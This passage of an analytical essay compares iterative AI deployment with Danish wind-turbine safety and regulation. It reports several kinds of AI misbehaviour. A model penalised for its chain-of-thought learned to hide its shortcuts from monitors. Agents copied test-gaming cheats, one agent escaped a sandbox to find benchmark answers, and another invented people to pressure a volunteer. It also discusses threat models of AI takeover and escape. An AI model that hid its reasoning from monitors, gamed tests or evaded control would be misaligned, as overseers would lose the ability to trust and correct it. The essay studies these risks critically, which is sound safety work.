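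Each generation faced the same puzzles, so part of the gain may come from memorising lucky solutions. But later models also found longer plans. In the block puzzles, the original model mostly managed plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation often managed up to 35. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection alone can substantially change what a model does.

In this case the selection rewarded correct answers. Users also select for other things, which nobody at the company chooses. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers are flattering, and people publish flattering answers one and a half times as often as frank ones. If each new model reproduces the mixture of published answers, the odds of flattery multiply by 1.5 every generation. After five generations they rise from 1:9 to about 7.6:9, so about 46% of answers are flattering. In practice, older and human-written text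 would slow this considerably.

Corrêa and colleagues warn that such an unwritten reward could work against a developer's safety training. It is also hard to inspect. OpenAI could look up how much weight it had given to thumbs-up ratings in April 2025, but no company has a list of the reasons people published some answers and discarded others. Under iterative deployment, users can therefore change the next version in ways its developer never intended, even if the developer ignores their ratings.

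### When fixing visible faults hides the others

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that training on human feedback damages the feedback loop. He compares it to a software manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors and hide others by making the software fail without displaying a message. The dashboard improves, but customers have as much trouble as before, and the company can't fix the hidden errors because it doesn't see them.

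Wentworth thinks training on human judgement works similarly, because people can penalise only the faults they notice. He stresses that the model does not need to be clever or intend to deceive. Training will favour any faulty answers that look good to the people rating them. The article gives other reasons trial and error might fail, such as a sudden jump in ability, but hidden faults can arise even if progress is slow.

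It is hard to detect when training has hidden faults instead of removing them. Suppose a model has 100 faults and its testers can see 80 of them. Training removes 60 of the visible faults, leaving 20 visible and 20 hidden. The model is much safer, although half of its remaining faults are hidden, up from a fifth. If training had instead removed only 30 of those 60 faults and taught the model to conceal the other 30, the testers would still see 20 faults, but the model would have 70 rather than 40.

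Wentworth considers the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that the problems usually come to light in a disaster, and that until now no disaster of this kind could easily have killed everyone. This is a fair reply about extreme risks, but in making it he concedes that most hidden faults have been survivable. He is less convincing when he calls reinforcement learning from human feedback "uniquely terrible" among methods for making AI safe, because by his own account any company that trains away symptoms without finding their causes can end up in the same position.

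Google has since measured something close to what Wentworth feared, in the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. The run did not contribute to any product. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes on the forum LessWrong.

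During the run, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, about four times as many, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement even though the model was cheating more.

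Google also had a comparable run in which the scoring could no longer take the reasoning into account, and the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but weaker evidence that it caused more cheating, because models often learn to take more shortcuts during reinforcement learning anyway.

Other companies have made the same mistake, with less clear results. OpenAI found that the models scoring some of its recent training runs could read the reasoning of the models they scored. It concluded that this had not damaged its ability to monitor them. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees. Anthropic had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating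 inadequate processes* argues that they make it harder to tell how well behaved current models are. Future models could also inherit the habit of concealment if Anthropic trains them on affected models' reasoning.

The strength of the pressure probably explains some of the difference. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that lightly training models against a monitor that reads their reasoning made them more capable and better behaved, but stronger pressure taught them to hide their intentions. A good result early in training therefore doesn't show that the method is safe to continue.

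### Using reports to find causes

One reply to Wentworth is that developers can learn from feedback without training on it. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should never train a model on the signal that shows them when it misbehaves. Google cites its own accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Danish owners' failure reports could only guide designers, because nobody could train a blade on them. When a blade buckled at Hinnerup, Grove-Nielsen learned from the report where to look. The test rig and later storms then provided separate evidence of whether the new design worked.

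AI developers sometimes look for the cause of a failure too. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery to the combination of reward signals, so it could change the combination rather than just penalise flattering phrases. It also traced some of its long-running model's misbehaviour to forgotten instructions. But the cause is usually harder to find in a model than in a turbine blade, because several training pressures may each contribute a little.

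Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to separate such pressures by measuring how much each one contributes when a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. If the method works on the largest models, a developer who receives reports of cheating could look for the part of the training that rewards it. This would bring AI development considerably closer to what Grove-Nielsen did with his broken blade.

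Mowshowitz's rule is harder to keep than it sounds, because a developer who tries eight remedies and releases the version with the fewest complaints has selected for a lack of complaints, even if no complaint was used in training. This pressure is much weaker than in training that uses complaints about every answer, since choosing one version out of eight conveys only three bits of information, but it accumulates over many releases. Developers can limit it by withholding some reports and tests from the people who choose between versions, and using that withheld material only to check the chosen version.

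A company that finds a fault in its AI model the week before a release can often train the symptom away in a few days, and its users will not be able to tell whether it has also removed the cause. A new turbine blade took months to design, but customers could see that the old one was broken.

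## What if a failure cannot be undone?

Vestas could replace every 7.5-metre blade it had sold because it knew where the turbines stood, and because a buckled blade harmed little apart from the turbine. The worst failures are irreversible, meaning that nobody can repair the harm and the developer cannot simply correct the design afterwards. When a blade struck and killed Terry Mehrkam, his death could not be undone, but other builders could still fit better brakes to their turbines the following week.

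Four kinds of AI failure meet this definition or come close to it: published weights that nobody can take back, harm that spreads before anyone notices, a fault that affects many copies of a model at once, and loss of human control. Some are worse than others, and a precaution against one can make another more likely.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, put its model Kimi K3.1 Pro into its own apps on 23 October 2026. It published the model's 2.8 trillion weights less than two weeks later, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Until then, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model. Now it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies that build such a model into their own products also inherit its flaws. The developer cannot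 make those companies install a correction.

Moonshot had reason to be careful with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had escaped from a test sandbox in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. The new model was also proving much better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that this ability came from security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

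Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal. An agent received a program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. Moonshot deserves credit for reporting this comparison, but the result is not reassuring. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the new training added about 57 percentage points and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth.

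In its defence, Moonshot argues that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need such tools, for example to check old code that rarely gets a security review. The argument about defenders is good. The comparison with closed models is weaker, because a criminal who uses a closed model has to get past filters and monitoring, and the company can close his account. If he runs open weights on his own machines, he faces none of this and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

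Few criminals own a computer that can run the model, which takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte per weight. But computers get cheaper, and the weights will stay available. Publication is only partly irreversible in the sense used here, because Moonshot can still make its next model safer. Nobody has needed to recall GPT-2, so how much it matters that published weights can't be recalled depends on what the copies can do.

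### Harm that spreads before anyone notices

Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly and slowly poisoned people. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth points out that a laboratory test could not have revealed the damage without running for decades on a large scale. Refiners could eventually remove the lead, but that did not help the people it had already harmed. Turbine builders had the same difficulty with slow fatigue cracks.

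Wentworth also imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works, and its plans spread online. Somebody later realises that it is easy to turn into a bomb, but by then nobody can withdraw the plans. Years of successful use would not have prompted anyone to check for this danger.

AI agents can spread a fault much faster than this by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that produced the wrong answer only for the faulty test.

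Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record that contained their teammates' code and marked it as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that had been caught. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid thinks that agents treat acceptance as permission, and also suggests that the record supplies them with a method. Both explanations are probably right. An agent stuck on an impossible test can use a working cheat even if a reviewer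 rejected it.

Warnings worked much better when they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not been labelled in the record, compared with 82% if it had already been recorded as accepted.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12% over the same period. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

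These experiments resemble the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents with impossible tasks shared a way to break in. The experiments are better evidence about causes, because Vaid could change one thing at a time. But most of them used a single OpenAI model, and the cheating harmed nobody. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

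The contagion also seems to have been reversible. The models' weights never changed. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated on a new problem 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had not. An operator could probably stop the cheating from spreading by clearing the shared record and starting new agents, though Vaid did not test this. But clearing the record would not undo anything the agents had already done to other people's computers.

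### One fault in a thousand places

Every copy of an AI model has the same faults from the start, so all the copies can fail at once without a fault having to spread. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI systems to order drugs, and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is one, whether the hospitals use different models or the same one. If they use different models that fail independently, more than ten failures in a year are practically impossible, and neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere together, there is a 0.1% chance each year that every hospital fails at once. A rollback might repair the model within a day, but until then there would be nowhere to send the patients. Common-cause failure can therefore do irreparable harm in cases where society could have absorbed independent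 failures.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet. They compare this danger to the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when many computers ran the same software. They conclude that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would increase the danger, because more products would depend on the same model.

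This is a drawback of caution. But their remedy includes publishing more model weights, which creates copies that nobody can recall. Publishing weights may not add much variety either, since companies that build on the same open model share its flaws.

### The attempt that has to succeed

If an AI system could stop people from switching it off or correcting it, there would be no next version for them to improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, build much of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on this possibility. The book's *Resources for Chapter 10* describes the task as getting useful work from an artificial superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe.

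Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test and correct an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them. At some point they will run one that is strong enough, and its circumstances will differ from those of every earlier test because it will have options that no earlier system had. The good behaviour that developers instilled beforehand has to carry over to these new circumstances. If it doesn't, nobody will be able to try again. Yudkowsky made the same point in his earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

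Turbines had no equivalent of this threshold. Enlarging a rotor from 10 metres to 15 increases the loads it has to bear, but does not enable it to stop its owner from applying the brake.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates the problem with a closer comparison, a space probe. Engineers cannot repair a probe in person. They can send it new software, but not if the fault is in the equipment that receives the software. In 1982 controllers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars an update meant to help its batteries, but accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna and never heard from it again. Similarly, rolling back an AI model works only if the failure leaves the rollback mechanism intact.

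In two of Wentworth's cases, developers might reach the critical attempt without realising it. In one, a model's abilities jump suddenly, so the developers have to get the first system after the jump right without any practice at that level. In the other, a model behaves well to deceive its developers, so testing it reveals nothing. In both cases, the developers would have a record of good results until the failure. A turbine builder with an untested brake could be in the same position, but would lose only one turbine.

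Defenders of iterative development can accept that the critical attempt is unique and still argue that earlier failures are useful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that developers might catch a weaker AI trying to take over and learn from it. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in similar but less dangerous conditions. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface. Unlike the moon, however, a model may behave differently in a rehearsal if it recognises the test.

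Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, made a similar reply to Yudkowsky in 2022. A comment on *Irretrievability* quotes his complaint that Yudkowsky confuses the claim that the critical attempt must succeed with the claim that nobody can learn from earlier failures. Christiano accepted the first and rejected the second. This seems right, since AISI and OpenAI learned a great deal from the incidents of 2026, in which agents did limited damage. Unfortunately, nobody can check how much of what they learned will apply to a system that could overpower them.

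People would probably learn the most from a failed AI takeover. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one commenter concedes that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try because it expects stronger rivals later. But the commenter objects that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a situation no earlier system had faced.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms, an AI researcher and novelist, defends iteration more modestly. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability, trained to accept correction and overseen by a very cautious team, which he thinks might notice a jump in ability and stop. His rough, deliberately pessimistic estimates are a 25% chance of disaster from a sudden jump, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what people actually want. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75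 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. This estimate counters Wentworth's view that the approach is bound to fail, but Harms himself thinks that building a superintelligence this way would be reckless.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic because they expect AI to change the world slowly. A new method may arrive suddenly, but organisations need years to build it into products and adapt to it. They contrast AlphaZero, a program that taught itself games such as chess in a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. AlphaZero could lose millions of simulated games without harming anyone, but the developers of self-driving cars had to expand real driving gradually.

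This is a good argument about the economic effects of AI, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the risks arise mainly when people put AI into use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a developer's own test, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not have delayed the attack.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, now thinks the critical attempt may be close. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He considers a takeover "something like a coin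 flip" if development continues as fast as possible. One of his examples, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), was the agent in AISI's July incident that invented people to pressure a volunteer.

A week later, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was nearer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such numbers in general, because an AI takeover has neither a 
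record, like the thousands of car accidents an insurer can use, nor a reliable model, like the rules from which a poker player can calculate the odds. They are right that Christiano's estimate is a personal judgement. But a company that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to train its next model, and if it goes ahead, it acts as if the risk were acceptable.

Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take between several months and a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company slowed down for safety, a thief could take its methods and race ahead. Theft would then release another set of weights that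 nobody can recall, and it could also deprive the company of the option to pause. Christiano admits that few people share his view, but the argument about theft does not depend on his estimate of the risk.

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book finds that it leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align an AI with human wishes, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Their argument about the critical attempt is sound without the answers, but they would need those answers to justify their confidence that the attempt will fail.

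### Making mistakes survivable

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that if society forbids trials until they are proved harmless, it also loses the discoveries that would have made people safer. He distinguished anticipation, the attempt to prevent harm in advance, from resilience, the capacity to recover from it. He usually preferred resilience, because people predict badly and waste effort on dangers that never appear. He thought anticipation made sense when people understood a danger well and knew how to prevent it.

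The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power, had argued that trial and error is suitable only if errors are likely to be small and quickly recognised. The Danish turbine accidents of 1978 met both conditions, because a thrown blade was obvious at once and usually destroyed only one machine. An AI takeover would meet neither. It also does not fit Wildavsky's exception, because the danger is poorly understood. Wildavsky's reasoning would therefore favour resilience, but nobody can rely on recovering from a loss of control.

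Resilience is a sensible aim for lesser harms. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences against attacks, all of which would help whatever AI turns out to be. Their recommendation to encourage open weights is more doubtful. They acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. But changing course would stop only future releases, because a government cannot recall weights that are already public.

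The Wright brothers combined trial and error with a good deal of anticipation. They had to experiment because the published tables of aerodynamic data were wrong, but they took care to make their mistakes survivable, as Jason Crawford recounts in *Developing a technology with safety in mind* (The Roots of Progress). Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, had died after losing control of a glider, so the brothers worked on control for years before they added a motor. They sometimes flew their gliders from the ground like kites, and when they were aboard they flew low over soft sand. Samuel Langley, who had more money and a head start, worked on power before control, and his last machine crashed into the Potomac.

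AI developers can imitate some of this by keeping a model in a sandbox and working on controlling it before they make it more capable. Crawford does not claim that the pattern transfers directly, and there are two obvious difficulties. First, the Wrights could see how far they were from the ground, but developers have no reliable measure of how much damage a new model could do if it escaped the sandbox. Second, everyone understood the danger of falling, while the dangers of a new technology can be harder to recognize. Crawford gives the contrasting example of early X-ray technicians, who adjusted the machines with their bare hands, which many later had to have amputated. Karnøe's warning that mistakes on large turbines had become too expensive to learn from also applies to AI, and a developer may not know in advance which mistakes those are.

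### What is it worth to wait?

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman would tolerate "bounded risks" that people understand, and he would not severely restrict access just to prevent every scam or major hack. But in September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He added that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). So for the worst harms, Altman, the best-known advocate of iterative deployment, demands something stricter than planned release, because companies must make their case before they train the model.

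Taken literally, Altman's standard would rule out every powerful model, since no test can show that a risk is zero. But he is right not to dismiss a 0.1% risk. If each release independently has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible failure, the probability of at least one such failure over 50 releases is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%.

Taking smaller steps does not automatically reduce the total risk of an irreversible failure. If a developer makes 100 releases instead of 50 and each is half as risky, the total is still 4.9%. It falls only if halving the step more than halves the risk, perhaps because small changes are much easier to test. Changes in the risk per release over time matter even more. If developers learn enough from use to halve the risk after every ten releases, the total over 50 is about 1.9%. If the models' growing abilities double it after every ten, the total is about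 27%. The case for gradual release therefore depends on whether developers learn faster than their models become dangerous.

How long a developer should wait before a release depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose a delay means losing 1 unit of benefits, the model has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and testing during the delay would catch half of such flaws. The delay then reduces the chance of harm by 0.5 percentage points. If the flaw would cause a loss of 20 units, the delay prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 20 = 0.1 units. That is less than the 1 unit of lost benefits, so the developer should release the model. If the flaw would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the delay prevents an average loss of 5 units, so waiting is better. The two choices are equal at a loss of 200 units.

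A company could therefore reasonably release a new writing assistant after a week of tests and hold back a hacking agent for months. If the model can distinguish the tests from real use, and they catch only one flaw in twenty as a result, the delay is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed 2,000 units. Waiting longer does little to make up for poor tests. No number of units can represent human extinction, so the calculation is most useful for harms that people could survive.

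It also leaves out that a developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish a model's weights. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why this difference matters. A government considering whether to flood a valley for a dam can preserve the valley now and build later, but not the reverse. If it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call option value. A small expected gain from the dam is then not enough to justify building now, even if the government does not mind taking risks.

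The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication would bring a benefit of 3 units if the model is harmless and a loss of 20 if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 10%. The expected value is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7, so publication seems worthwhile. But the developer could first run the model on its own machines for a year, withdrawing it if necessary, and find out whether it is dangerous. If the delay causes a loss of 0.5 and the developer then publishes the model only if it is harmless, the expected value rises to 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 = 2.2. Moonshot left itself less than two weeks for such a trial.

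Option value does not always justify delay. If the year reveals nothing, the developer has lost 0.5 and faces the same gamble as before. A rival may also publish a similar model in the meantime, in which case holding back no longer protects anyone. Developers also learn many things about a model only by letting people use it, whereas a valley can be studied while it is left untouched. For most models, the reasoning therefore favours a release that the developer can withdraw over publishing the weights or withholding the model.

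Starting with a small group of users can limit the damage further, but only if the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a flattering chatbot leads one user in 10,000 into a disastrous decision before its developer notices. A release to 100 million people would harm 10,000 of them, while a trial with a million would harm 100. The benefit varies across the four kinds of irreversible failure.

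| Failure | Does a limited release reduce the harm? |
|---|---|
| Weights that nobody can recall | Hardly, because one copy outside the company is enough |
| Harm that spreads before detection | Yes, if the first users can't pass it on to others |
| Common-cause failure | Yes, because fewer people depend on the model |
| Loss of human control | Only if the danger comes from rare events in use |

How well a limited release protects against loss of control depends on what would lead an agent to escape. If each task carries a one-in-a-million chance that an agent escapes for good, 1,000 tasks carry a risk of 0.1%, while 10 million tasks make an escape almost certain. Limiting the release would then greatly reduce the risk. But if a model would escape whenever it saw a good opportunity, the first few users, or even the developer's own staff, might give it one.

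## Which Danish safeguards does AI have, and which does it lack?

An AI model can do harm while only its developer's staff are using it, so outsiders need a way to inspect it and stop it before release. Danish law gives outsiders these powers over wind turbines. Under the Danish Energy Agency's *Order on technical certification and servicing of wind turbines etc* (2023), almost any turbine with a rotor area above 5 square metres must have a certificate by the time it starts running. The certifier must recall the certificate if it finds serious faults, and the agency can order an owner to stop a dangerous turbine immediately. Even under the much looser rules of the 1980s, Risø could withhold its approval.

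No general-purpose AI model needs such a certificate in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Outside organisations test many of the leading models, but mostly on terms the developer sets.

### Evaluators who need permission

OpenAI has supported independent tests of unfinished models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it listed the British and American government institutes, METR and Apollo Research among its testers. But OpenAI kept a good deal of control over what the public learned. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed these terms, but Danish buyers would have trusted Risø less if Vestas's press office had approved its findings.

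After the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one outside assessment. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI and examine how it tests its models for deception and similar faults. They can read the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on their requests for further access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. But it takes no payment, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its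 unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research has a longer assignment, with six people inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

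*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes critics who say this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

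Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it does not fulfil the promise, which seems fair. METR's part looks the most promising, because METR will set its own priorities as it searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour. Goodfire will act more as a consultant than an inspector, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four can block a release. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model or hold one back. These evaluators can only publish their findings, persuade or decline to take part.

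American companies have since promised more outside checking. On 29 September, six of them signed an accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to adopt internal controls, have an external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to read the results. The accord states that these steps may later become law.

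OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but need minimum standards for their controls only by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore have no agreed standard to check against for the first month. They also have no deadline for finishing their work.

Danish wind power also relied for a time on a voluntary agreement by electricity companies to buy power from turbine owners. Heymann and Nielsen consider this perhaps the most critical requirement for a successful project. The agreement lasted until 1992, when the two sides fell out and the government fixed the price at 85% of the normal household rate. A voluntary arrangement can evidently work for years, but someone may have to enforce it once the parties' interests diverge.

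### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

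OpenAI gave a different account, saying that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had granted her this access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

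Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements because OpenAI has not published the details. If OpenAI is right that the employees mishandled secrets, it had good reason to dismiss them. But whatever the real reason for the dismissals, employees will tell evaluators less if they believe an honest conversation could end their careers.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended that work, and six weeks later it announced two further assessments with METR. The access was narrower than Altman had promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

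California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The law does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who made one would need protection from another source.

### What developers have to report

Danish turbine owners pooled their production figures voluntarily. Today they also have a legal duty to report accidents. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act impose similar duties on AI developers, but the definitions differ in important ways.

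| | Danish turbines | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Accidents or damage that endangered people, domestic animals or property, or would do so if the turbine kept running | Injury or death from loss of control or stolen weights; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights |
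| To whom | Danish Energy Agency | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| What the public sees | A list of valid certificates | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No routine publication of reports |

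The Danish rule covers near misses. If a blade cracks and the owner stops the turbine in time, the owner still has to report the crack and give the suspected cause. Before restarting the turbine, the owner must repair the fault, test the safety functions and notify the agency. If the agency suspects a fault in a whole series, it alerts the product safety authority.

SB 53 would not cover many AI near misses. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than the billion dollars of damage that the law treats as catastrophic. A model's deception counts only if it subverts the developer's controls, materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so lawyers could dispute whether the attack happened outside such an evaluation. The law does require large developers to send the state regular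 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these can't replace a list of things that went wrong.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how much can stay out of public view. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its evaluators. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right and comparable, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. Some may have been trivial, and a company that counts small incidents carefully shouldn't look worse than one that doesn't count them. A shared definition and a public record would let outsiders see which incidents were serious and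 which companies were counting carefully.

Bonta is suing over unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older and broader areas of law than SB 53. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Both sides have a point. OpenAI has disclosed more than the law clearly required, which is why critics know so much about its failures.

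The European Commission may act as well. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Reuters. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it can ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The companies could argue that the exemption covers agents that escape during an evaluation, though the argument is weaker if the agents ran on a model that customers could already use.

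### Who can apply the brake?

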